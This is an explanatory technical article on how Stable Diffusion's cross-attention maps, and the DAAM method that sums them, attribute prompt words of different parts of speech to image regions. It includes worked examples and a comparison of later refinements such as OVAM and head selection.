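# Cross-attention attribution in Stable Diffusion: how words of different parts of speech map onto image regions

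## What is a cross-attention map in Stable Diffusion?

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate a picture to match a short description called the prompt. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed the first version with computing power from Stability AI, and it came out in August 2022. Its makers published the trained network, unlike the makers of rival systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, so Stable Diffusion became the model in which outsiders could record what happens as an image forms.

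Stable Diffusion uses cross-attention layers to guide the image with the text prompt. For every location in the image, each of these layers calculates how much weight to give each token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of a word). One token's weights across all locations form a small grey-scale picture called its cross-attention map. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up such maps to get one heat map per word. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", they obtained separate maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking". They also compared nouns, verbs, adjectives and other kinds of words by the regions their maps highlight.

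### From noise to image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced Stable Diffusion's design. Most of the data in a digital photograph describes detail that people cannot perceive, and earlier diffusion models, which worked directly on pixels, used much of their computation on it. Training the most powerful of them took between 150 and 1,000 days on a V100, a graphics processor of the time. In the new design, a pair of networks called an autoencoder first learns to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and to restore them from it. The generator then works only on latents.

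According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per cell. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which takes 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so a cell in its top left corner corresponds to a patch in the top left corner of the image. This correspondence makes it possible to lay a map of the latent over the finished picture.

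To train the generator, its makers take the latent x₀ of a real image and mix in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ sets the mixture. When it is near 1, the latent is almost clean, and when it is near 0, the latent is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level t and the image's caption, and learns to predict the noise that was added. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of denoising steps. In each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, a fixed rule removes part of it, and the result goes back into the network. Tang and colleagues ran 30 steps per image; 50 is also common. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference by a factor that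 users often set to 7.5. This technique, called guidance, ties the image more closely to the text. After the last step, the second half of the autoencoder decodes the latent into pixels.

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, though most newer generators use a transformer instead, according to the history *Image Generation Models* (2026). The U-Net's first half shrinks the grid in stages, from 64 by 64 cells down to 8 by 8, and its second half expands it again. The U-Net receives the prompt through cross-attention layers at every stage.

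### The prompt as 77 vectors

The U-Net receives a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, from a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match captions with images. Stable Diffusion 2 uses an open counterpart, OpenCLIP. Each vector contains 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,024 in Stable Diffusion 2 (Podell, English et al., 2023, *SDXL*).

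The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, adds a start token before them and an end token after them, and then adds padding tokens until there are 77. It truncates longer prompts. With one token per word, "two dogs chase a red ball" becomes a start token, six word tokens, an end token and 69 padding tokens. Each token has a fixed vector in a lookup table. A transformer then revises these vectors over several layers, mixing some content from other vectors into each one. The U-Net receives all 77 revised vectors.

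The mixing runs in one direction only. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write out the rule: before the encoder turns its internal scores into weights, it adds a mask M, where

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if j > i

The mask gives later positions a score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero, so the vector at position i can draw only on positions up to i. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, gives a reason for the mask that had little to do with images. It left open the option of starting from a ready-made language model or adding text prediction as a second training task. The text encoder that Rombach and colleagues trained for their own model had no such mask, and Stable Diffusion acquired it by using CLIP.

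Word order considerably affects the maps because each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The start token's vector is therefore the same for every prompt. The end token's vector can carry information about the whole prompt, and CLIP uses it as its summary of the text. In a prompt containing "two dogs chase", the vector for "dogs" can include information about "two" but not about "chase". Similarly, the vector for "red" is the same whether the next word is "ball" or "barn", but the vector for "ball" can include information about "red". English usually puts adjectives before their nouns, and in such phrases information can pass from the adjective to the noun but not from the noun to the adjective.

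The padding tokens, which come last, also contain information about the prompt. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that CLIP does nothing to keep the prompt's content out of them. When they masked the vectors of all the words in "A photo of dog", Stable Diffusion still drew a dog. The dog disappeared only when they also masked the first few padding tokens. They showed this on a few example images, but Chen and colleagues ran a larger test. They took 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", with animals drawn from a list of 17, and masked all five word vectors. At least one of the two animals, or a blend of both, still appeared in 96% of the images, compared with 98.5% without masking. The share of images with both animals properly separate fell from 12.25% to 3%. So a word can influence the picture through tokens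 other than its own, and its own map will not show that part of its influence.

### Queries, keys and values

A cross-attention layer computes three kinds of vector, each using a separate matrix learned in training. Each image location gets a query, computed from its image features, which are the U-Net's current numbers for that location. Each token gets a key and a value, both computed from the token's text vector. The layer compares queries with keys to determine how much each token counts at each location. The value is the content that the token supplies there.

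If the queries form the rows of a matrix Q, the keys those of K and the values those of V, the whole operation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with output AV

The product QKᵀ has one score for each pair of location and token, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then turns the scores at each location into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The output AV gives each location a weighted average of the value vectors, which the U-Net uses to update its features there.

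The attention matrix A has one row per location and one column per token, so on the finest grid it has 4,096 rows and 77 columns. A token's cross-attention map is its column reshaped into a grid, which is 64 by 64 in this case.

Softmax runs along the rows, across the tokens, which is easy to miss when looking at a map. The weights at each location therefore always add up to 1, and one token's weight can rise there only if others fall. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) points out that adding the maps of all the tokens gives 1 at every location, which is a blank picture. All the information is in how each location's total is divided among the tokens.

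For example, suppose the prompt is "red car". At one location on the car, the scores (after division by √d) are 5 for the start token, 1 for "red" and 2 for "car". This example omits the end and padding tokens to keep the sum short.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Weight if the start token scored 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start token | 5 | 148.41 | 0.936 | 0.665 |
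| "red" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| "car" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.047 | 0.245 |

The third column adds up to 158.52, and each weight is the token's share of that sum. The start token's large share is realistic. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured average weights above 0.9 for it in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. The word "car" gets less than 5% of the weight, even though the location is plainly part of the car.

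In the last column, only the start token's score changes, from 5 to 3, but the weight of "car" rises fivefold even though its score stays at 2. A bright spot in a word's map can therefore mean that the word matched the location well or that the other tokens matched it badly. The absolute weight is also not very informative. If "car" gets 0.047 on the bodywork and 0.005 on the road, its map will show a clear car once the grey scale is stretched to fit that range.

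The map also leaves out the value vectors. In the example, the layer's output is 0.936 times the value vector of the start token, plus 0.017 times that of "red", plus 0.047 times that of "car". If the value vector for "car" were twenty times as long as the one for the start token, the two would contribute about equally to the output, but the map would be the same.

### Many maps for every token

The description so far covers one layer at one denoising step. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) counts 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4: five each on the 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 grids, and one on the 8×8 grid at the bottom of the U-Net. Each layer has eight attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values, so there are 128 heads in all. Over 50 denoising steps, they produce 6,400 maps for each token in a single image.

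The maps differ in resolution because the U-Net works on grids of different sizes. In a 512-pixel image, one weight on the finest grid covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and one on the coarsest covers 64 by 64. Each cell in a coarser grid takes in more of the scene, which helps determine the layout, while surface appearance needs the finer grids. Voynov and colleagues showed this by generating one image from two prompts. When they gave "green lizard" to the coarse layers and "red cube" to the fine layers, the result was a red lizard.

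They also measured this by combining 50 object words with 20 appearance words in both orders, which gave 2,000 prompts. They made eight images from each prompt and compared the average weight of the two words at each layer. Coarse layers gave proportionally more weight to the object word, and fine layers to the appearance word. Half of the appearance words named a style, which applies to the whole picture, so the result is not purely about adjectives that describe an object. Still, it suggests that looking only at coarse maps favors nouns over adjectives.

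Attention heads also differ, though less obviously. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) ranked the 128 attention heads for each of 34 visual concepts, such as material, animals and geometric patterns, by how often each head responded most strongly to words for that concept. To test the ranking, they disrupted heads one after another by multiplying the maps of the prompt's words by −2. In one image of a copper object, the look of copper disappeared after they disrupted the 11 heads ranked highest for material. When they started with the lowest-ranked heads instead, it stayed visible until they had disrupted 71. They warn that a head ranked low for one concept may matter a lot for another. A map from a single head may therefore show only one aspect of what a word contributes.

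The maps also change from one denoising step to the next, but Yi and colleagues found that a token's map already had a recognisable shape after about ten of 50 steps, when the latent was still mostly noise.

Getting a single map per word requires selecting from these many maps or combining them. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a method for making sure that every object in a prompt appears in the image, uses only the 16-by-16 maps, on the grounds that they hold the most meaning. Tang and colleagues combine all of the maps.

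### Parts of speech and the question of attribution

Parts of speech are classes of words. In "two dogs chase a red ball", "dogs" and "ball" are nouns, "chase" is a verb, "red" is an adjective, "two" is a numeral and "a" is an article. Articles, along with words such as "of" and "and", are function words, which give a sentence its grammatical structure but don't name anything that can be depicted.

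Dependency grammar links the words in a sentence in pairs, each with a governing word and a dependent. In "two dogs chase a red ball", the verb "chase" governs its subject, "dogs", and its object, "ball". "Dogs" governs "two", and "ball" governs "a" and "red". Tang and colleagues used two standard programs to label words automatically, spaCy for parts of speech and CoreNLP for dependencies.

Stable Diffusion receives no part-of-speech labels. Its U-Net gets 77 vectors and applies the same formula to each, whether the token is a noun or a comma. If verb maps differ systematically from noun maps, the difference must come from what the text encoder and the U-Net learned from captioned images.

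Attribution here means working out which parts of the image belong to which word. Tang and colleagues phrase the question as "How does an input word influence parts of a generated image?" "Ball" seems easy, since a person can outline the ball and compare the outline with the map. "Red" presumably belongs to the ball's surface, but the map might also spread to a reddish evening sky. "Chase" is harder to locate. Tang and colleagues raise the same difficulty with "people running", where the running could be in the knees and feet alone or also in the swinging arms. "Two" belongs to the dogs only as a pair.

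"Belong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a region depicts what the word names, or that the region would have come out differently without the word. A cross-attention map records where a token received weight, which doesn't directly measure either. Researchers took an interest in these maps because they closely resemble the layout of the finished picture, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) showed for words such as "bear" and "bird".

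## How does DAAM make one map for each word?

Tang and colleagues call their method DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps. DAAM records the cross-attention maps of every token in the prompt while Stable Diffusion makes an image. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the image and adds up those that belong to the same token. The sum is a heat map that is brighter where the token received more total weight. To turn the heat map into a definite region, DAAM keeps only the pixels above a chosen fraction of the map's maximum.

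DAAM needs no training or labelled images. It doesn't change the picture because it only copies numbers that the model already computes.

### Why Tang and colleagues chose attention

Most methods for finding which inputs affected a neural network's output use gradients or perturbation. Tang and colleagues considered both before choosing attention.

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Here, the output would be a pixel and the input would be a word's vector. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, works backward through the network from one output number to all of the inputs. Each pixel therefore needs its own backward pass, and Tang and colleagues count a separate pass for every denoising step as well. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 30 steps, that makes about 7.9 million passes, so they judged gradients intractable. Computing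 a value for each of 16 by 16 patches instead of every pixel would take 7,680 passes. That is still far more computation than making the image, but it could be feasible, and Tang and colleagues don't discuss it.

Perturbation means changing the input, for example by deleting a word, and comparing the outputs before and after. In the DAAM paper's pilot experiments, even minor changes gave very different images, which spoils the comparison. If deleting "red" from "two dogs chase a red ball" also moves the dogs, a pixel-by-pixel difference will attribute the dogs to "red".

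Using attention took less computation. Earlier research on language models had found that attention can indicate which words matter, and *Prompt-to-Prompt* had shown that cross-attention follows the layout of the image. Attention weights also already lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to combine. These are good reasons to expect informative maps, but they don't establish that a map shows what a word caused. Tang and colleagues mention this doubt in their limitations and defend attention scores as the "most feasible method".

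### Collecting and enlarging the maps

Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 attention heads, so a run of 30 denoising steps produces 3,840 maps for each token. The 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 grids supply 1,200 maps each, and the single layer on the 8×8 grid supplies the other 240. DAAM combines these maps, which contain about 6.5 million weights in total, into one map for the token.

Maps of different sizes can't be added cell by cell, so DAAM first enlarges each one to the size of the image. It uses bicubic interpolation, a standard way of resizing photographs that computes each new pixel from the 16 nearest cells and gives nearer cells more influence. The enlarged map changes smoothly instead of in blocks, but interpolation can't add detail. If one coarse cell covers both a dog's back and the grass behind it, that cell has only one weight for both, and enlarging it blurs the boundary.

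Laying the enlarged map over the image assumes that each cell affects the patch of the image at the same position. Tang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the U-Net and the decoder are convolutional, so they compute each location from its neighbours. This is only roughly true of Stable Diffusion, because its U-Net also contains self-attention layers, in which every location can draw on every other. What a word contributes at one place can therefore spread to another without appearing in the word's map.

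### Adding up and thresholding

Once the maps have the same size, the heat map for token k is

Dₖ[x, y] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ ( F↓ᵢⱼₗₖ[x, y] + F↑ᵢⱼₗₖ[x, y] )

Here x and y are a pixel's coordinates. The index i runs over the layers, j over the denoising steps and l over the attention heads. Each F is one enlarged cross-attention map for that token. F↓ comes from the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid, and F↑ from the half that expands it. Like the single maps, the sum leaves out the value vectors.

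The region for the token then follows from a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), which is a number between 0 and 1:

Rₖ[x, y] = 1 if Dₖ[x, y] ≥ τ · max Dₖ, and 0 otherwise

The term max Dₖ is the highest value in the same heat map. Tang and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on nouns and chose 0.4.

Suppose an image has only 4×4 pixels and a token has two maps, one of 2×2 cells and one of 4×4 cells. The coarse map has weights of 0.1 and 0.1 in its top row, and 0.2 and 0.5 in its bottom row. Copying each of its cells into a block of 2×2 pixels enlarges it to the size of the image, with simpler arithmetic than the bicubic interpolation DAAM uses.

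| Row of pixels | Coarse map, enlarged | Fine map | Sum | Region at τ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

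The highest sum is 0.9, so the cut-off is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and five of the 16 pixels pass it. The pixel in the bottom right corner has no weight in the fine map, but it passes because the coarse cell covering it has a weight of 0.5. In the same way, coarse maps can include a strip of background at the edge of a real object.

The weights in the example are much larger than real ones, but if every weight were a tenth as large, the maximum and the cut-off would be too, and the same five pixels would pass. For the same reason, adding up the maps gives the same region as averaging them. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, write DAAM as an average, and then average only the attention heads most relevant to a concept.

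A relative threshold also gives every token a region, however little weight the token received. Even if a comma's map is very faint, its brightest pixel and the pixels close to it in value form a region. This affects any comparison of how much of the image different words cover.

### From tokens to words, and the pass without text

In the formula, Tang and colleagues treat k as a word, but many less common words consist of several tokens. Users of their released program see only whole words. Given the prompt "A dog running across the field.", the program generates the image and saves separate heat maps for words such as "dog", "running" and "field". An early DAAM demonstration program from October 2022, which uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, averages the maps of a word's tokens. If one token has a sharp map and another has a diffuse one, the word's map will be a blend of the two.

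Guidance makes the U-Net run an extra pass without the prompt at each denoising step, which produces a second set of cross-attention maps. In that pass, the position that "dog" would occupy holds only an end token or a padding token. The formula covers only the pass with the prompt, since it computes F from the prompt's vectors. The early demonstration program doesn't separate the two passes, however, so half of the maps it sums for "dog" come from the pass without the prompt. Two programs described as implementations of DAAM can therefore produce somewhat different maps for the same image.

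### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Tang and colleagues released the first version of their paper in October 2022 and published the final version at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The basic idea stayed the same, but the settings and most of the experiments changed.

| | First version, October 2022 | ACL paper, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | an earlier Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.0 base |
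| Denoising steps | 50 | 30 |
| Rule for removing noise | PNDM | DPM-Solver |
| Enlargement | even spreading, with bicubic as an option | bicubic |
| Images in the test on nouns | 150 in each of two sets | 500 in each of two sets |
| Score in that test | average precision | mean intersection over union |
| Other parts of speech | coverage of the image | human ratings and overlap between maps |

Results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The figures for how much of the image each part of speech covers come from the first version, which used the older model. Tang and colleagues also released a revision between the two, which already used the newer model and 30 steps but only 100 images per set. Its scores differ from those in the ACL paper, so a reader may find two sets of figures for what looks like the same experiment.

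The change in enlargement matters more than it seems to. In the first version, DAAM divides a cell's weight evenly among the pixels that the cell covers. If the map has to grow by a factor of c in each direction, every pixel gets

weight of the cell × (1/c)²

This preserves the total weight of the map. Bicubic interpolation instead gives each pixel roughly the full weight of its cell.

In the small example, c is 2, so with even spreading the coarse cell with a weight of 0.5 would give only 0.125 to each of its four pixels. The highest sum would then be 0.525 and the cut-off 0.21. Five pixels would still pass, but the third pixel in row 2 would replace the bottom right corner. The effect is stronger on the real grids, where a given weight on the 16×16 grid would add one sixteenth as much to each pixel as the same weight on the 64×64 grid. The heat map would then depend mostly on the fine layers,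 whereas with bicubic interpolation the coarse layers count in full.

### Do all layers and steps help?

Adding up everything is the simplest choice, and Tang and colleagues tested whether it is also the best with an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of a method to see what they contribute. They compared the regions for nouns with outlines that people had drawn by hand, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and mIoU is the mean over many pairs. They limited the sum to the first or last few denoising steps and varied how many they included, then did the same with the layers, starting from the coarsest or the finest grid. They concluded that all steps and layers contribute positively.

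A more detailed test of the layers partly contradicts this. In *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) tried every combination of the three larger grids in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used 600 images of 20 kinds of object, made from simple prompts such as "A photograph of a dog", and images made from 1,100 captions of more complex scenes. Three annotators outlined the main object in each image. The table gives the mIoU in per cent, after two clean-up steps that sharpen the regions.

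| Grids included | Simple prompts | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64×64 only | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| 32×32 only | 30.5 | 16.1 |
| 16×16 only | 71.5 | 57.0 |
| 64×64 and 32×32 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| 64×64 and 16×16 | 70.5 | 60.3 |
| 32×32 and 16×16 | 67.0 | 53.5 |
| all three | 70.4 | 58.2 |

The 16×16 grid alone scores about as well as all three grids together, which supports the decision in *Attend-and-Excite* to use only those maps. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues attribute this to the grid's place deep in the U-Net, where the network mainly processes meaning. Adding the 32×32 grid slightly lowers the score whenever the 16×16 grid is already included. For example, adding it to the other two grids lowers the score on captions from 60.3 to 58.2. Tang and colleagues could not have found this drop, because they added grids in order of size and so never tested the finest and coarsest without the middle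 one.

The two studies used different models, images and clean-up, so Tang and colleagues may still be right about Stable Diffusion 2.0. But the claim that every layer helps doesn't hold in general. If the 16×16 maps locate objects best, the even spreading in the first version of DAAM also looks like a poor choice, because it gives those maps less weight. Neither study reports on the single 8×8 layer. Leaving it out would reduce the number of maps per token in Stable Diffusion 1 from 3,840 to 3,600.

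Both ablations were scored only on objects, which is a serious gap for a method that people also apply to verbs and adjectives. Voynov and colleagues found that the fine layers give relatively more weight to words for appearance. Dropping those layers does little harm to the map for "dog" but might do more to the map for "rusty", and neither ablation tested this.

The evidence on denoising steps is more consistent. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried single steps, early steps only and late steps only, and they too got the best results from using all the steps.

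### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can make maps only for words in the prompt. This is a problem for outlining objects automatically, because a caption may call a dog a "puppy" or imply an object without naming it. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues solved this with open-vocabulary attention maps (OVAM), which can be made for any word.

OVAM relies on the fact that a cross-attention map needs only the image's queries and the text's keys, so one can keep the queries and exchange the text. The user first generates an image from the prompt as usual and stores the queries from every layer and denoising step. The user then writes another text, called the attribution prompt. The text encoder turns it into vectors X′, and each layer's own key matrix W turns those into new keys:

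K′ᵢ = X′Wᵢ

The map for token k of the attribution prompt is

Dₖ(X′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ resize( softmax(Qᵢⱼₗ K′ᵢₗᵀ / √d)ₖ )

The indices i, j and l again stand for layers, denoising steps and attention heads, and K′ᵢₗ is the part of the new keys that belongs to head l. Q contains the stored queries, d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the subscript k selects the column for that token. "Resize" enlarges that column to a common size by bilinear interpolation, a simpler method than bicubic interpolation. If the attribution prompt is the same as the original prompt, the keys are also the same, and the map matches DAAM's except for the resizing method.

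Marcos-Manchón and colleagues demonstrate this with "monkey with hat walking", the prompt Tang and colleagues had used. They generated an image from it and then used "mouth" as the attribution prompt. The map highlights the monkey's mouth, although the original prompt doesn't mention one.

The word "mouth" can still get a different map on its own than in a longer attribution prompt, because all the tokens in the prompt share the attention weight and the words before "mouth" affect its vector.

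The word "mouth" can't have influenced this image, because the model never received it during generation. The map shows that the image features around the monkey's mouth match the key for "mouth". DAAM uses the same calculation for words that were in the prompt, so a map that closely fits an object doesn't prove that the word caused the object to appear.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also ask whether an ordinary word is the best description of an object. Instead of choosing a word, they use optimisation to find a vector. They start with one token for the object, set to the vector for the object's name, and one for the background, set to the vector for the start token, whose map tends to cover the background. They then compare the two tokens' heat maps with a hand-drawn outline, measure the error at each pixel, and reduce it by adjusting both vectors with gradient descent, leaving the image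 unchanged. The procedure needs only one outlined image per kind of object and takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

Without any clean-up, OVAM with ordinary words scored 66.2% on the simple prompts and 48.4% on the captions. DAAM's scores were exactly the same, as expected. For captions that didn't contain the object's name, DAAM had been modified to use other words, as OVAM can. OVAM's higher scores with ordinary words, 70.4% and 58.2%, therefore come entirely from the clean-up. The optimised vectors raised the scores to 79.7% and 66.1% even without clean-up.

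The stored queries were the same in both cases, so the improvement shows that the image features contained more information about object locations than the vectors for the objects' names could extract. Some errors in a DAAM map therefore occur because the word's vector is a poor search term, and a noun with a poor map may still have a clearly drawn object in the picture. The optimised vectors are useful for outlining objects, but they don't correspond to any English word, so their maps can't be used to compare nouns with verbs or adjectives.

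## How well do the maps find the objects that nouns name?

To check the maps for nouns, Tang and colleagues compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. At their preferred threshold of 0.4, the maps reached an mIoU of 58% to 65%, about three times the score for marking the whole image. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 60% share three quarters of their area.

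### The test on generated images

Tang and colleagues took 100 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and outlined objects, and generated an image from each. They made 100 more images from captions in which they had randomly swapped the nouns, so that "a man riding a horse" might become "a man riding a cake". Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have met such scenes in training, so the second set tests whether the maps still work when the combination of objects is new. (The figures here are those of this smaller revision, not of the ACL paper.)

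Two annotators used Photoshop to outline every object that appeared in an image and was named by a countable noun in its prompt. Only one of them annotated each image, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

The table gives the mIoU in per cent, first for nouns that name one of the 80 kinds of object that COCO outlines and then for all countable nouns.

| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
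| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |

Marking the whole image scores about 20% because the average object covers about a fifth of the picture.

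Mask2Former is a segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects. Its developers trained it on hand-drawn outlines of COCO's 80 classes, such as cats and cakes. It beats DAAM by 19 points on those classes but loses by 22 to 28 points when all nouns count, because it has no label for anything outside its list. Tang and colleagues tested two other models with the same 80 classes, and on the unswapped captions each of the three kept 39% of its 80-class score when all nouns counted. The simplest explanation is that about 39% of the outlined objects belonged to the 80 classes and that the models scored zero on the rest. So DAAM beats them on all nouns mostly because their vocabulary is short.

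CLIPSeg also learned from outlines, but it accepts any phrase, so it doesn't have this handicap. It beats DAAM by 11 to 14 points in every column.

STEGO learned to group similar parts of images without any outlines, so it is a fairer comparison. DAAM leads it by a wide margin on the 80 classes but by only 7.1 and 3.8 points on all nouns. Tang and colleagues think DAAM probably leads because it has access to the prompt. If the 39% estimate is right, STEGO scored higher than DAAM on the nouns outside the 80 classes in the unswapped captions, at roughly 65% against 58%. This weakens the claim that DAAM is better at finding objects in general, and Tang and colleagues don't discuss it.

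Swapping the nouns lowers DAAM's score by 4 points on the 80 classes and by 2.4 points on all nouns. That is a small drop for such odd scenes, and the scores of Mask2Former and CLIPSeg fall by about as much on the 80 classes.

A threshold of 0.4 scores best in three of the four columns, though Tang and colleagues write that it works best throughout. On all nouns in the swapped captions, 0.3 scores 0.6 points higher. With 100 images, that difference means little, and either threshold seems defensible. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers every score.

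### Ranking the attention heads

DAAM adds up the maps from all 128 attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1, including heads that respond mainly to materials or styles. If those heads blur the map of an animal, leaving them out should sharpen it. That requires identifying the heads that matter for animals.

Park and colleagues supplied one in 2024 with head relevance vectors. A head relevance vector is a list of 128 numbers, one per attention head, that rates how strongly each head responds to one visual concept. They built the vectors as follows:

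1. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they listed 34 concepts and ten words for each. "White", for example, is a word for color.
2. They generated 2,100 images. For 1,000 of these, the prompt was "A photo of a" followed by the name of an object, and the other prompts came from a website where users share them.
3. At every denoising step, they drew one word at random for each concept and ran each word through the text encoder separately. In every attention head, they turned the 34 words into keys and matched these with the image's queries. Softmax across the words then gave one map per concept.
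4. They averaged each map over all locations. The concept with the highest average won one point for that head.
5. At the end, they scaled each concept's 128 totals to add up to 128, so that an average head has a relevance of 1.

The third step uses the same trick as OVAM, so the words don't have to be in the image's prompt.

With 50 denoising steps per image, each head contributes 105,000 points. Weights are larger in some heads than in others, so a plain sum would favor those heads. Counting only the winning concept avoids this, but the result also depends on which concepts are on the list. Adding "pets" would presumably take points away from "animals", even though the model had not changed.

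The ranking also predicts the effect of disrupting heads for concepts beyond the copper example. Park and colleagues used CLIP to score how well images still matched a concept's words, with 30 to 150 images per measurement. For all nine concepts they scored, the match fell sooner when they started with the highest-ranked heads. They repeated the procedure on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model with about 1,300 cross-attention heads. In one image, a sofa disappeared after they disrupted the 211 heads most relevant to furniture, but when they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had disrupted 711.

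They also computed separate vectors for each denoising step. The vectors clustered by concept rather than by step, so a head that responds to animals in early steps generally still does so in later ones. It is therefore reasonable to choose heads once and use them for all steps.

### Keeping only the heads for animals

In 2026, Park and colleagues used the vectors to make a selective version of DAAM. They generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten for each of ten animals, from prompts such as "photo of a monkey". For each image they averaged the maps of the 30 heads most relevant to animals and compared the result with a mask from Grounded-SAM, which outlines objects named in a text. The mIoU is again in per cent.

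| Attention heads included | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 128 (DAAM) | 74.90 | 75.40 | 62.61 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.36 | 70.01 | 53.86 |
| 30 most relevant | 76.98 | 77.65 | 67.85 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.69 | 74.12 | 63.15 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.54 | 61.72 | 46.49 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the 30 most relevant heads score 16 points higher than the 30 least relevant, so the heads differ in how well they locate an animal. But even the least relevant heads reach 61.72%, which suggests that information about the animal's position is spread widely through the network.

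The gain over DAAM is much less certain. At a threshold of 0.4 it is 2.25 points, and it disappears with 20 or 40 heads instead of 30. Park and colleagues chose 30 heads using the same 100 images they used for the comparison, so part of the gain may be luck.

Choosing the heads most relevant to animals may also help for another reason. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found that the 16×16 maps locate objects best. If the heads for animals happen to be concentrated on that grid, choosing them would help regardless of their link to animals. Averaging the 30 heads most relevant to an unrelated concept would test this, but Park and colleagues don't report such a test.

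They describe their findings as preliminary and acknowledge that they tested only one model and one kind of object. The prompts are also easy, since each names only a single animal. Another model, Grounded-SAM, drew the reference masks, so the scores measure agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

Selecting heads may be more useful for ambiguous words. Park and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and the image contained both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse", which sums over all heads, covered both. The map from the 30 heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, and the map from the 30 most relevant to electronics covered only the computer mouse.

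This is a single image, but the 2024 study by Park and colleagues gives some reason to take it seriously. They strengthened a word's maps in the heads for the intended meaning and weakened them in the heads for the unwanted one. They tried ten ambiguous cases, including "lavender" as a color and "Apple" as a brand, with ten images each. Human raters judged that 15.9% of the images showed the wrong meaning, down from 63.0%.

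### Labelling every pixel of a photograph

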